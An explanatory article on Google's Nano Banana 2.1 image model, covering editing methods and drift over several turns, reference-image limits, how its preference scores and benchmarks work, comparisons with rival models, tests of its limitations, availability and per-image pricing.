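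### Why a small edit can change the whole picture

Models like Nano Banana take a photograph as input and generate a new picture, whereas a brush in ordinary photo software changes only the pixels it touches. Even the parts the user didn't ask to change, such as wallpaper in the background, are usually redrawn, so their fidelity depends on how accurately the model captures and reproduces the original.

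Both steps can lose detail. At Nano Banana 2's 1,120 tokens per input image, a photograph of 24 million pixels comes to about 21,000 pixels per token. A token holds far more than a single colour, but it can hardly record every thread in a carpet. (The drawing stage may also receive a more detailed copy of the photograph. Google hasn't said.)

Output size is another limit. The largest 3:2 picture that Nano Banana 2.1 produces is 5,056 by 3,392 pixels, so even a flawless edit of a 6,000 by 4,000 camera picture would lose more than a quarter of the pixels. The two shapes also differ slightly, so the model has to crop or stretch the image a little.

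### One photograph, three ways of editing

Suppose the photograph shows a blue sofa with two striped pillows, a bookcase, and a framed family portrait on the wall.

The simplest way to edit a photograph is to upload it and type an instruction, such as "Add a floor lamp to the left of the sofa." The user doesn't mark a region, so the model has to work out where the lamp goes, how tall it should be and which way its shadow falls. Google tells developers that the model will match the original's style, lighting and perspective, and gives the example of putting a knitted wizard hat on a cat. Users can remove objects, change colours or restyle the whole picture in the same way. The model may also change things the user didn't mention, such as tidying a bookcase in the background.

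In mask-based editing, the user traditionally paints over the object to change with a selection tool. Google's developer guide also describes a "semantic" mask, a written description in which the user names the thing to change and asks for everything else to stay exactly the same. In the guide's sample prompt, the user asks the model to change a blue sofa into a vintage brown chesterfield and leave the room, the lighting and the pillows on the sofa unchanged.

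That prompt is harder than it looks because a chesterfield has a different back and seat. If the pillows kept their exact pixels, they might float or sink into the leather, so the model has to keep the same pillows but move them. The user hasn't explained that "unchanged" means something different for the pillows than for the wallpaper.

A painted mask allows a guarantee that a description doesn't. If $m$ is 1 inside the painted region and 0 outside it, software can combine the original photograph $x$ with the generated picture $g$:

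$$y=m\,g+(1-m)\,x.$$

Every pixel outside the region then matches the original. But the sofa's new shadow stops at the edge of the mask, so most tools soften the edge or select a slightly larger area.

According to 杨, users of 2.1 can modify a selected part of a picture without regenerating the whole picture. That would be true in an app that pastes the edited part back into the original. But in Google's sample code for the sofa, the developer sends only the photograph and a sentence, so nothing forces the model to keep the bookcase unchanged. Developers who need a guarantee can paste the edited part in themselves, provided that the model has kept the room in the same position. If the picture has shifted by five pixels, the skirting board will have a visible break.

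The third way is multi-turn editing, in which the owner asks for further changes in the same conversation. After the sofa edit, the owner might ask the model to "make the lighting a bit warmer" and then to "turn the lamp on". In the API, the developer continues the conversation by attaching the ID of the previous request. Google recommends this as the way to refine a picture, because the user can look at each result and ask for a small correction.

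Google's main example of editing over several turns is an infographic about photosynthesis, made in English and then translated with the instruction to update it to Spanish and "not change any other elements of the image". The model can't follow that instruction literally because the sample code also changes the picture's shape. The first request specifies no shape, which produces a square, and the second asks for 16:9, so the model has to rearrange the layout to fill the wider frame. Spanish text also often takes more room than English. Keeping the shape and size the same from one turn to the next helps limit unwanted changes.

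### How errors build up

In a chain of edits, each edit starts from the previous result, so the model treats a mistake in the second picture as a real part of the room when it makes the third.

Small details tend to be lost first. In a 1K picture with a 3:2 ratio, a portrait that takes up 5 per cent of the width is only about 63 pixels wide, and the faces in it are much smaller. After the sofa edit, those faces may be slightly less distinct. Making the lighting warmer can cause the model to redraw them, using only the less distinct version unless it also refers to the original. After a few more turns, the portrait may show different people.

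Other errors affect the whole picture. Suppose each edit shifts the brightness by an average of $b$, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. After $n$ edits, the average shift is $nb$, while the random part has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ because random errors partly cancel. With made-up values of $b = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$, on a scale of 255 brightness levels, the standard deviation is three times the average shift after one edit and equal to it after nine. After that, the average shift is larger. A slight tendency to smooth skin or make light more golden could therefore be invisible in a single edit and obvious after fifteen.

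Drift can also come from the compression that many image models use. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, convert a picture's pixels to a compressed form and back with every edit. *REED-VAE*, a 2025 paper by Almog, Shamir and Fried, shows that these conversions alone add noise and artefacts that accumulate. The researchers reduced the damage by training the compressor on pictures that had already been through it several times. It's unclear whether any of this applies to Nano Banana 2.1.

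*EdiVal-Agent*, a benchmark from 2025, tests drift more directly. It uses software to list the objects in a photograph, writes a chain of three edits from nine types of instruction, and checks separately whether the model carried out each edit and whether it preserved everything else. The models tested included the original Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. The share of fully successful results fell with each turn, because every edit up to that point had to be right. GPT-Image-1 was strong at following instructions but weaker at preserving the rest of the picture.

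The owner can limit the damage by putting the sofa, the lamp and the lighting into one request, so that the model redraws the room once instead of three times. However, the model is more likely to miss something as the list grows. When a result is bad, the owner can also go back to the original photograph rather than ask the model to repair it. Supplying the original again as a reference image may help too, because it gives the model a clean view of the portrait.

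### What Google says has improved

Google claims that 2.1 makes fewer unrequested changes, which Gangwar reported for Google Pics, and is more consistent over several turns.

These claims are separate because a model could make fewer stray changes in a single edit and still drift over ten, if the remaining changes all went in the same direction. It could also keep a face steady for ten turns while rearranging the books behind it. Neither claim comes with a figure for the older model's error rate or for how much the new model reduces it.

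Unwanted changes were still a problem in December. Keverenge (2026), in *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds*, credited 2.1 with progress but counted them among the biggest frustrations of AI image editing. Alessio and Segaran promoted Nano Banana 3 for "durable multi-turn edits", much the same feature Google had advertised in 2.1.

### Keeping a person recognisable

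Faces are the hardest test of consistency because most people would notice a slight change in a familiar face, such as the eyes moving further apart, but few would notice a larger change to an object, such as an extra shelf in a bookcase.

Researchers often measure likeness with a face recognition network, which turns each face into a list of numbers, or vector. For the original face $u$ and the edited face $v$, they calculate the cosine similarity

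$$s=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and lower when the faces differ.

Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, used this measure in its 2025 paper on FLUX.1 Kontext. Its researchers edited a picture of the same person repeatedly and compared the face after each edit with the original. Similarity fell more slowly for their model than for rival models from OpenAI and Runway. The company was testing its own product, so the ranking deserves some suspicion, but it had no obvious reason to invent the decline in its own model. The paper also introduced 1,026 editing tasks built from 108 pictures, and 193 of the tasks involved placing a known character in a new scene.

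Turning someone's head or making them laugh lowers the similarity score even if the likeness is perfect, while a model that pastes the same expression into every picture scores very well. But a storyboard needs characters' expressions and poses to vary. In a demonstration of Nano Banana 2, Raisinghani's prompt for six pictures of three fluffy animals building a treehouse asked for the same identities and clothes throughout but different expressions and angles. It also asked for only one of each character per picture, presumably because the model sometimes drew the same animal twice.

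A user may ask for something the photograph doesn't show. In one example, Google starts with a portrait of a man and asks for a profile, then other angles, to get views of him from all sides. A picture taken from the front contains little information about the shape of his nose from the side, so the model has to guess. Google advises including the pictures already generated in each later request, which keeps the guesses consistent with one another, though they can still all be wrong. That hardly matters for an invented character, but a real person's friends may not recognise the profile.

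### How many reference images?

Nano Banana 2.1 accepts up to 14 reference images per request. Google divides them by what they show, and the division varies by model.

| Model | Images of objects | Images of characters | Images for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2.1 | Up to 10 | Up to 4 | None listed |
| Nano Banana 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 4 | None listed |
| Nano Banana Pro | Up to 6 | Up to 5 | Up to 3 |
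| Nano Banana 2 Lite | Up to 14 | None listed | None listed |

Each model, including Lite, can take up to 14 images in total, but Google says Lite isn't optimised for multiple references or for editing over several turns. The original Nano Banana works best with no more than three input images.

Google sometimes states 2.1's limits in images and sometimes in subjects. In its table for developers, it allows "up to 4 images of characters", while in its list of limitations it refers to the resemblance of up to four characters and the fidelity of up to ten objects. The two character limits are the same for someone with one photograph of each person, but someone with a front view and a side view of two people has reached the first limit and only half of the second.

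The limits are probably not strict cut-offs for each kind of picture. In Google's own sample code for 2.1, the developer sends five separate pictures of people and asks for an office group photo with everyone making funny faces. That is one more person than the documented maximum. The most likely meaning is that the service accepts 14 images of any kind, and that Google expects a good likeness for the first four people. (The sample may simply be left over from Nano Banana Pro, whose limit is five.)

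### Did the limits fall?

Raisinghani wrote in the launch post for Nano Banana 2 that it could maintain the resemblance of up to five characters and the fidelity of up to 14 objects. The figures for version 2.1 are four characters and ten objects, which looks like a step backwards.

Nano Banana 2.1 has the same documented limits as Nano Banana 2, four characters and ten objects. Google's API guide already listed those limits for Nano Banana 2 in July 2026, ten weeks before 2.1 came out. Another description of Nano Banana 2 gives different limits, but that discrepancy predates 2.1.

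Google Cloud allows up to 14 images in a prompt, so a user couldn't supply a separate picture for each of five characters and 14 objects. The launch figures must therefore be alternative maximums, allowing either up to 14 objects or up to five characters with fewer objects. One prompt in the launch post supports this, since it asks for "14 characters and items" having fun on a farm and counts them as a single group. The API guide instead divides the 14 images into groups of ten and four.

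That doesn't account for the fifth character. Google may have found during the preview that likenesses became unreliable with five people, or the launch post may describe what worked in Google's own apps. The figure of five may also be a mistake, as it is the limit for Nano Banana Pro. Developers should plan for four characters.

### Example: two people, a lamp and a living room

Suppose the owner of the living room runs a small lighting shop and wants an advertisement with two of her staff, Ana and Ben, sitting on the sofa next to a new lamp. She has a photograph of each person, one of the lamp and one of the room. These count as two character images, one product image and one place image, which is well within the limits.

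Google's template for combining images names each element and the image it comes from. The owner might use it to write: "Seat the woman from the first image and the man from the second image on the sofa in the fourth image. Place the lamp from the third image to the left of the sofa. Keep the room unchanged, and match the light on the people and the lamp to the light from the window."

The model then has to reconcile four photographs that don't fit together:

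- Ana's picture may be a close-up taken with flash, so the model has to remove the flat light from her face and add light from the window without altering her features.
- If the photographs show only heads and shoulders, it has to invent the legs, the hands and perhaps most of the clothes.
- Nothing in a product photograph on a white background shows how tall the lamp is. If the owner doesn't add "150 centimetres tall", she may get a table lamp standing on the floor.
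- The camera was at head height for the portraits and perhaps lower for the room, so pasting the faces in would look wrong even with perfect edges.

The model must also match each feature to the right person. All the references enter the same model, which has to connect a phrase like "the man from the second image" with the correct one. When it fails, Ana's glasses can end up on Ben, or the two faces can become more alike. This gets harder as the number of people grows, which is probably why Google allows fewer characters than objects. Small errors also matter less for objects, since a lamp with a slightly different switch is still good enough for most advertisements.

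*MultiRef*, a 2025 benchmark, gives some idea of how difficult such combinations were for open systems. Its 990 synthetic and 1,000 real-world tasks each require a model to use several references, such as a subject from one picture and a pose, depth map or style from another. The best model tested, OmniGen, reached 66.6 per cent of the score of the reference answers on the synthetic tasks and 79.0 per cent on the real-world ones. OmniGen is much older than Nano Banana 2.1 and almost certainly weaker, so these results are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of how well Google's model would perform.

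Cropping the references helps because if Ben's photograph also shows a colleague and a coffee machine, either may turn up in the living room. Image models in the tests on July news copied stray objects from search results in the same way. The owner could also use the two spare character places for a second photograph of each person from another angle, which would give the model more information about their appearance.

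She may get a better result by placing the lamp first and adding the people once the room looks right. The model then redraws the room twice but the faces only once. If she later wants a different lampshade, she can mask the shade and paste only that area of the new version into the finished picture, which leaves Ana and Ben unchanged.

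## How good are its images?

In Google's own tests, people preferred Nano Banana 2.1's images to those from Nano Banana 2 and the more expensive Nano Banana Pro. In blind comparisons by the public that included other companies' models, it finished slightly behind OpenAI's best model. The Decoder tried it on release day and still preferred Pro.

### Google's tests

Google reports ten tests in the model card for Nano Banana 2.1. Three cover new images (overall preference, infographic design and infographic accuracy) and seven cover editing. *Nano Banana 2.1 de Google* (Blanco, 2026) gives the scores for overall preference and infographic accuracy, both with and without thinking.

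| Model | Overall preference | Infographic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2.1 with thinking | 1,050 ± 14 | 0.521 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 without thinking | 1,015 ± 13 | 0.328 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 990 ± 7 | 0.179 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 935 ± 8 | 0.265 |

Developers can't turn thinking off in 2.1, so "without thinking" probably means the minimal level.

The biggest gains were in editing, according to *谷歌深夜偷袭OpenAI！白菜价打赢Pro* (2026), an article by 新智元, a Chinese outlet that covers AI. Version 2.1 scored 1,049 for mask-based editing, against 965 for Nano Banana 2 and 927 for Pro. It scored 1,106 for keeping several characters consistent, 128 points more than Nano Banana 2 and the largest rise in the card. Even with thinking turned off, it beat Pro in every test.

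An automatic grader marks infographic accuracy on a different scale. The other scores in the two paragraphs above are preference scores, which Google computes from people's choices.

### How a preference score works

A rater sees two pictures that different models made from the same request, and picks the better one. After many such choices, each model gets a score $R$, chosen so that the gaps between scores match how often each model wins. The usual formula comes from chess, where Arpad Elo used it to rate players. The expected share of wins for model A against model B is

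$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

There are two common ways to find the scores. In the chess method, every comparison moves both scores a little:

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S-P).$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the step. With $K = 32$, a model at 1,050 that beats one at 990 gains about 13 points, and if it loses it drops about 19, because a loss is the more surprising result. The final scores depend slightly on the order of the comparisons. The other method avoids this by taking all the votes together and finding the scores that make them most probable. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times model $i$ beat model $j$, a computer maximises

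$$\sum_{i\neq j} w_{ij}\,\log P(i \text{ beats } j).$$

Google DeepMind said its "Elo" scores for Nano Banana 2 came from side-by-side human ratings, but it didn't state the method or the scale constant. If the constant is the usual 400, the leads in the October card work out as follows.

| Comparison | Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 over Nano Banana 2, overall preference | 60 | 59% |
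| 2.1 over Pro, overall preference | 115 | 66% |
| 2.1 with thinking over 2.1 without, overall preference | 35 | 55% |
| 2.1 without thinking over Nano Banana 2, overall preference | 25 | 54% |
| 2.1 over Nano Banana 2, mask-based editing | 84 | 62% |
| 2.1 over Pro, mask-based editing | 122 | 67% |
| 2.1 over Nano Banana 2, several characters | 128 | 68% |

These are real improvements, but a user who switches from Nano Banana 2 would probably still prefer the old model's picture about 40% of the time.

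Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every model would leave all the expected wins unchanged. Whoever runs the test therefore has to choose where to centre the scale. The seven overall scores in Google DeepMind's card for Nano Banana 2 average 999, which suggests that Google centres each test on 1,000. Scores from different cards therefore shouldn't be compared. Nano Banana 2 scored 1,073 in February, or 1,079 with thinking and search, and 990 in October, but the model hadn't got worse. Its February score was higher because that test included some weak models, such as the original Nano Banana at 942 and xAI's Grok Imagine Image Pro at 906.

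The gaps between models, however, changed little. Nano Banana 2 led Pro by 52 or 58 points in February, depending on its settings, and by 55 points in October. Google got similar results when it repeated the test, which makes 2.1's 60-point lead more credible.

### What the margins mean

The "±" figures show how much a score might change if Google collected new votes in the same way. They are probably 95 per cent intervals, the usual choice, though Google doesn't say so in the card for Nano Banana 2.

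The margin on a lead is larger than the margin on either score. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the 60-point lead over Nano Banana 2 is

$$\sqrt{14^2+7^2}\approx 16,$$

so the true lead is probably between 44 and 76 points, or 56 to 61 per cent of comparisons. That much precision would take roughly 2,000 direct comparisons between the two models.

The lead of 2.1 *without* thinking is less certain, at 25 points with a margin of about 15. If the published figures are standard errors instead of 95 per cent intervals, that margin roughly doubles, and the lead could be zero. The 60-point and 115-point leads hold in either case.

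Thinking accounts for 35 of the 60 points by which Nano Banana 2.1 leads Nano Banana 2. In the older model, thinking and search together added only 6 points to overall preference, which is within the margin of error. Thinking may help 2.1 more because it makes better use of a plan or because it thinks for longer.

### What Google leaves out

The margins of error cover only chance variation in the votes, not the choice of raters or prompts. Google hasn't said who the raters were, which prompts it used or whether it included models from rival companies.

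The choice of prompts can easily affect the result more than luck does. Suppose (with made-up numbers) that 2.1 beat its predecessor on 75 per cent of portraits but only 43 per cent of diagrams. It would win 59 per cent of comparisons on an equal mix, the same figure as in the card. It would win only 46 per cent if one prompt in ten were a portrait and the rest were diagrams, so the older model would appear better.

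Google DeepMind disclosed somewhat more about how it tested Nano Banana 2. It said it measured overall preference on GenAI-Bench, a public set of prompts. It also described two other kinds of prompt set. New sets covered skills such as lettering, infographics and multi-image editing, while "regression sets", drawn from popular uses of earlier models, were used to check that nothing had got noticeably worse. Experts also rated some educational pictures one at a time. Google may have kept this approach for 2.1, though the prompts could still differ.

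The February card included rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite and Grok. The October comparison may have included only Google's own models, because the four overall scores in the first table average about 998 on a scale centred on 1,000. This is weak evidence, since a rival that scored around 1,000 would fit equally well.

The infographic scores need the most caution. Nano Banana 2.1 scored 0.521 with thinking on, nearly three times Nano Banana 2's 0.179, but more than half of that gain disappears with thinking off. 新智元 interpreted the gain as meaning far fewer mistakes in educational pictures.

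Search may explain some of it too. In February, Pro scored 1,102 ± 13 for factual infographics, between Nano Banana 2 with thinking and search (1,114 ± 14) and without them (1,074 ± 12). In October, Pro scored higher than Nano Banana 2 (0.265 to 0.179), so Google probably ran the older model without search this time. If it gave search to 2.1, the comparison favors the new model.

It is also unclear what 0.521 is a fraction of. If it's the share of infographics with no errors, nearly half contain at least one. If it's an average mark, the typical infographic may have several small faults or one serious one. Either way, the geography teacher should check the labels on the volcano poster before printing it.

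### What the public preferred

The best independent evidence comes from Arena, formerly LMArena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see pictures from two models and vote without knowing which company made which. Google can't choose the prompts because visitors write their own.

新智元 reported that, on release, 2.1 ranked fourth for editing with several images, fifth for making images from text and sixth for editing a single image. Nano Banana 2 ranked seventh, eleventh and fourteenth on the same leaderboards. Only three versions of OpenAI's GPT Image ranked above 2.1 for editing with several images, so on that leaderboard Google was the second-best company and Pro ranked below 2.1.

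Ranks don't show how large the differences between models are. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's boards by the Chinese technology site IT之家, warns that the scores measure users' taste rather than ability, that readers shouldn't compare scores across boards, and that models within the margin of error count as tied. In mid-November, for example, IT之家 treated two Gemini language models as joint leaders of the general board although their scores were four points apart. The difference between fourth and sixth place may also be meaningless.

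Still, Arena's results agree with Google's where the two can be compared. According to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, Nano Banana 2 led Arena's text-to-image board early in 2026 with 1,280 points, 32 more than GPT Image 1.5 at 1,248. Its lead was also 32 in Google's own February test, with thinking and search. The exact match is luck, because both leads have margins of error of several points, but the agreement is good evidence that Google's raters and Arena's visitors had similar tastes. It would therefore be a little too easy to dismiss Google's results just because they come from a company benchmark.

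Nano Banana 2 didn't change, but it fell from first to eleventh on that board in about seven months as the competition improved. By the last week of November, ByteDance's new Seedream 5.5 had entered the image board in only eleventh place with 1,296 points, more than the leader had early in the year. Arena recalculates its scores as models come and go, so comparisons across months are rough. Version 2.1 brought Google back near the top, but not to first place.

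### Is Nano Banana Pro still better in real use?

The Decoder accepted that 2.1 did better in Google's tests but argued that Pro usually makes better pictures in practice. gen-ai.news, summarizing The Decoder's article in *Google's new image model Nano Banana 2.1 generates better images* (2026), expects 2.1 to narrow but not close the gap with Pro, because automated metrics can miss what matters in complicated pictures.

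Automatic grading could explain the infographic accuracy score, but not the other results. The main result, Google's overall preference score, comes from people looking at pictures, and they put Pro 115 points behind.

The Decoder's own test, as Blanco describes it, used one prompt, a horse riding an astronaut, and took the better of two images from each model. Pro's picture looked more realistic, with more natural colours and proportions, while 2.1 got the scale wrong, making the horse the size of a pony.

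Asking for a horse riding an astronaut is a good test because pictures of astronauts riding horses are much more common, so a model has to follow the words rather than reproduce the usual picture. But one request can't show which model is better. If Google's figures are right, Pro should still win about 34 per cent of comparisons. If Pro were the better model and won 60 per cent, its win here would be less than twice as likely as under Google's figures. Blanco calls the test an anecdote, which seems fair.

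Blanco suggests that readers try 20 requests from their own work on 2.1, Nano Banana 2 and Pro. This is sensible for someone choosing a model, but it would show only large differences. On Google's figures, 2.1 should beat Pro in about 13 of the 20, but if the two were equally good, 2.1 would still win 13 or more 13 per cent of the time. A reader would need around 75 requests for a four-in-five chance of a statistically clear result.

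The evidence is better for a narrower version of the objection. In February, Google's raters preferred Pro to Nano Banana 2 for some kinds of editing, even though Nano Banana 2 won easily on overall preference and visual quality.

| Google's February 2026 tests | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 1,079 ± 7 | 1,021 ± 5 | 1,047 ± 5 |
| Visual quality | 1,140 ± 6 | 1,043 ± 5 | 975 ± 5 |
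| General editing | 1,065 ± 9 | 1,051 ± 10 | 995 ± 8 |
| Editing objects and surroundings | 1,029 ± 8 | 1,042 ± 10 | 976 ± 8 |
| Combining one to three images | 1,037 ± 8 | 1,056 ± 12 | 1,014 ± 9 |

The figures for Nano Banana 2 were measured with thinking and search turned on. Someone who mostly combined photographs could reasonably have found Pro better at the time, regardless of the overall score. In its own benchmark, IMG.LY, which sells design software, gave Nano Banana 2 an average quality score of 4.25 out of 5, ahead of Pro, but it recommends Pro for work that depends on exact brand colours.

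By October these exceptions had shrunk. Google reported that 2.1 beat Pro in all its editing tests, and Arena's voters ranked 2.1 above Pro for combining several images. So The Decoder is probably wrong about the average picture. Pro may well still be better at some jobs, such as matching a brand's colours or drawing an unusual scene at a believable scale, but nobody has tested 2.1 on enough of them to be sure.

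### Rivals in autumn 2026

OpenAI was Google's strongest competitor in image generation. Its GPT-Image-2 led an image leaderboard in the summer with 1,386 points, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*, and OpenAI had released GPT-Image 2.5 by mid-September.

The closest hands-on comparisons all date from just before 2.1, so they show how far Google had to catch up. *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026), from the French business site Journal du Net, compared the models in four tests, ranging from making a picture from scratch to combining several references. Neither model won all four, a respectable result for Google given that GPT-Image 2.5 was half a year newer.

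*Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a larger test in which 13 production professionals judged the leading models and found no overall winner. GPT Image 2 was best for precise commercial work, with close adherence to the request and realistic pictures, but it was slow. Nano Banana 2 suited quick rounds of changes, and Alibaba's Qwen Image 2 was good for controlled editing. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 Klein was useful for trying out ideas, and its FLUX.2 Pro for detailed finishing. The test also included real photographs. GPT Image 2 ranked above them overall, but had no statistically clear advantage when judges compared its images directly with the photographs.

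Rebules also notes that judges agree less about pictures as models improve, which affects every preference score. Bad hands and garbled lettering make a poor model easy to spot. When both pictures are competent, one rater wants drama and another wants a plain product shot, and their votes cancel out. A 59 per cent win rate can therefore mean that nearly everyone saw a slight improvement, or that most people saw a large one and a sizeable minority disliked the change.

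Small open models were also catching up. *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026) reported on 23 September that Alibaba's new model beat Nano Banana 2 in Alibaba's internal benchmarks. The new model has 7 billion parameters and can make a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020. Alibaba's claim deserves the same caution as Google's claims about its own models, and Google replaced Nano Banana 2 two weeks later. Even so, anyone with a good gaming computer could now run something comparable with Google's February flagship at home.

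None of these comparisons shows that 2.1 beats OpenAI's best models at any particular task, and Arena's voters ranked three of those models above it for combining images. Nano Banana 2 did better than GPT-Image-2 on the pictures of July's news, probably because of search, so 2.1 may have a similar advantage on recent subjects.

### Demonstrations by users

新智元 also collected examples from users. A user called ibexdream had 2.1 draw a banknote showing an old philosopher whose hair turns into a maze. The user then asked for a new serial number, different small lettering at the sides, a banana held by the philosopher like a telephone, and a ribbon with a motto. The maze, robe and beard stayed the same. In a third step, the model turned the whole note into an oil painting.

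Another user, BG-VC, supplied a photograph of a fashion model and separate pictures of a top, a skirt, a bag, shoes and earrings, and asked for six scenes. The face and all five items stayed recognisable in every scene, and each picture was a first attempt.

These tasks are harder than most benchmark prompts, and the banknote is an especially good test of local changes because engraved lines make any redrawing easy to spot. But users tend to share successes, and six good pictures in a row could come from a model that fails fairly often. A model that succeeded 61 per cent of the time would produce such a run about once in twenty tries.

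### Known limitations, and how to test them

In the model card, Google says that 2.1 still has trouble with small text, long passages of text, keeping characters consistent, telling left from right, reasoning about three-dimensional space, and getting facts right. Google doesn't say how often these problems occur, but a user can get a rough idea with a few simple tests. It's best to repeat each test several times in fresh conversations, because a single picture may be unusually good or bad.

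**Small text and long passages.** Resolution is part of the problem. In a 1K portrait picture, a full page with 50 lines of text has only about 25 pixels per line, so a letter such as "e" is roughly ten pixels high. At 4K it is about 40. The GDELT Project's *Addressing The Text Rendering & Translation Issues Of Our Nano Banana Pro* reports that most of the infographics its researchers made with Pro had nearly flawless text, but a few had large areas that were almost illegible. The researchers tackled the problem by changing both the resolution and the prompt.

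To test 2.1, supply a paragraph of about 60 words and ask for a poster that reproduces it exactly, once at 1K and once at 4K. Then type out what the poster actually contains and compute

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}+\text{missing}+\text{extra characters}}{\text{characters in the original}}.$$

If errors in the text disappear at 4K, low resolution caused them. If the letters are sharp but the words are wrong, a larger image won't help, and adding the text afterwards in other software is safer. IMG.LY gives similar advice for headlines made with Nano Banana 2.

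General likeness is hard to score, so a test of character consistency should use an invented character with details that anyone can check, such as a scar through the left eyebrow, one green sock and one yellow, and a coat with five buttons. The tester makes a first picture, uses it as the reference for ten new scenes, including a side view and a big laugh, and counts how many details are still correct in each. For a real person, a better judge is a friend of theirs who hasn't seen the original photograph.

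To test whether the model puts objects on the correct side, a user can request a red cup and a blue cup on a table, with the red one on the viewer's left, then swap the colours or the sides in later requests. A model that placed the cups at random would get about ten of 20 pictures right, and would get 15 or more right only 2 per cent of the time. A harder test is to request a man facing the viewer with a watch on *his* left wrist, which should appear on the right side of the picture.

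**Three-dimensional reasoning.** One test uses three different toys in a row on a table, with a tall one partly hiding a short one. The model is given a photograph taken from the front and asked for the view from the opposite side. The left-to-right order should reverse, and the short toy should now stand in front of the tall one. The result can be compared with a real photograph from that side, though the toys' backs don't count because the first photograph doesn't show them. The Decoder's horse image failed a related test, in which the model had to work out how large one body should be next to another.

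You can test for factual errors by requesting an infographic with facts that are easy to look up, such as the first 20 chemical elements with their symbols and atomic numbers, and checking every entry, including the ones that look right. A second test uses a less familiar subject, such as ten dates in the history of your town, first without Search and then with it. If Search corrects the dates, the model lacked the information. If the text that comes with the picture gives the right date but the picture shows another, the model had the right date and made the error while drawing.

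Google listed two more faults in Nano Banana 2 that are worth checking for in 2.1, especially if you edit by drawing on a photograph. The older model sometimes followed only part of an instruction about a marked area, and could leave the user's ink in the finished picture. It also occasionally pasted parts of the input image into the result. One way to check for leftover ink is to circle a cup in bright red, ask for a green cup in its place, and enlarge the area around the new cup. The large gain in mask-based editing suggests that 2.1 should do better here, but a rater may prefer a picture with a faint red line to one with the wrong cup, so a preference score can't show that the fault is gone.

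## Where was it available, what did it cost and what replaced it?

Google added Nano Banana 2.1 to Search on the day it released the model. Schwartz reported that Robby Stein, a vice-president of product for Search, told people to open the Google app and tap the banana icon under the search box. Stein described the model as "rolling out", and Schwartz wrote that it was already working in AI Mode by early afternoon in New York.

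Google had added image generation to Search in stages. In October 2025 it added the first Nano Banana to Lens, its tool for searching with a camera or a picture. AI Mode followed in December. In July 2026 Google brought image generation to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, so people could come across it without looking for an AI tool.

Schwartz doubted that AI Overviews had the new version in October, but he offered this as an impression and reported no test. If he was right, Google was running two image models in Search at once, and the volcano poster might have come out better in AI Mode than in AI Overviews.

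According to Raisinghani, when Google launched Nano Banana 2 in February, it expanded the feature to 141 more countries and territories and eight more languages, and offered the model in phone and desktop browsers as well as the Google app. Stein's instructions for 2.1 mention only the app, but Google had little reason to drop the browsers. The new version also reached users outside the United States. Loupia (2026) told French readers the next morning, in *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1*, that they could use it in AI Mode and the Gemini app.

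### Other Google products

Blanco listed most of the other places to find the model on release day. The table adds Google's platform for businesses and Google Pics, which got the model on 16 November.

| Product | What people use it for |
|---|---|
| Gemini app | Conversations with Gemini, including requests for pictures |
| Google Ads | Making pictures for advertisements |
| Flow | Making video and images |
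| Stitch | Designing the screens of apps and websites |
| Google Pics | Creating and editing images |
| AI Studio | Trying out models in a browser before building with them |
| Gemini API | Calling the model from a developer's own software |
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI | Running AI models in a company's systems on Google Cloud |

The teacher with the volcano poster needs only the Gemini app or AI Mode. The lighting shop owner could make her advertisement in Google Ads or Google Pics. She would need the API only if she wanted her website to generate pictures automatically.

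Google's terms for ordinary users are clearest for the models released before and after 2.1. In February, Google made Nano Banana 2 the standard image model in all three modes of the Gemini app (Fast, Thinking and Pro). AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers could still use Nano Banana Pro by regenerating a finished image from its three-dot menu. Keverenge reported that in December Google offered Nano Banana 3 to all Gemini users aged 18 and over, with limits that depended on their subscription. Version 2.1 very probably had similar terms, with free use up to a limit and a higher limit for people who paid.

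Developers also have a free tier, but it covers only certain models, according to Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing*. Google uses material from the free tier, but not from paying customers, to improve its products, so someone uploading photographs of two employees has a good reason to pay the few cents.

### The price of an image

Google halved the price. Blanco gives the figures below, which he took from The Decoder, for images that developers make through the API.

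| Model | 1K | 2K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2.1 | $0.0336 | $0.0504 | $0.0756 |
| Nano Banana 2 | $0.067 | $0.101 | $0.151 |
| Nano Banana Pro | $0.134 | $0.134 | $0.24 |

The 2K price for Pro is an inference. Google counts 1,120 tokens for a Pro image at both 1K and 2K, so both sizes should cost the same.

Token counts explain the other prices as well. A 1K image from 2.1 also comes to 1,120 tokens, which makes the rate

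$$\frac{\$0.0336}{1{,}120}=\$30\text{ per million tokens}.$$

The same rate gives exactly the listed prices at 2K (1,680 tokens) and 4K (2,520 tokens). Nano Banana 2 works out to $60 per million tokens, and Pro to $120 at 1K. Google therefore lowered the price per token and kept the number of tokens per image the same.

A 4K square image has 16 times as many pixels as a 1K one but costs only 2.25 times as much, so a million pixels cost about 3.2 cents at 1K and less than half a cent at 4K. Drafting at 1K still saves money. Ten 1K drafts and one 4K image cost about 41 cents, compared with 76 cents for ten attempts at 4K, although the final image may differ a little from the draft.

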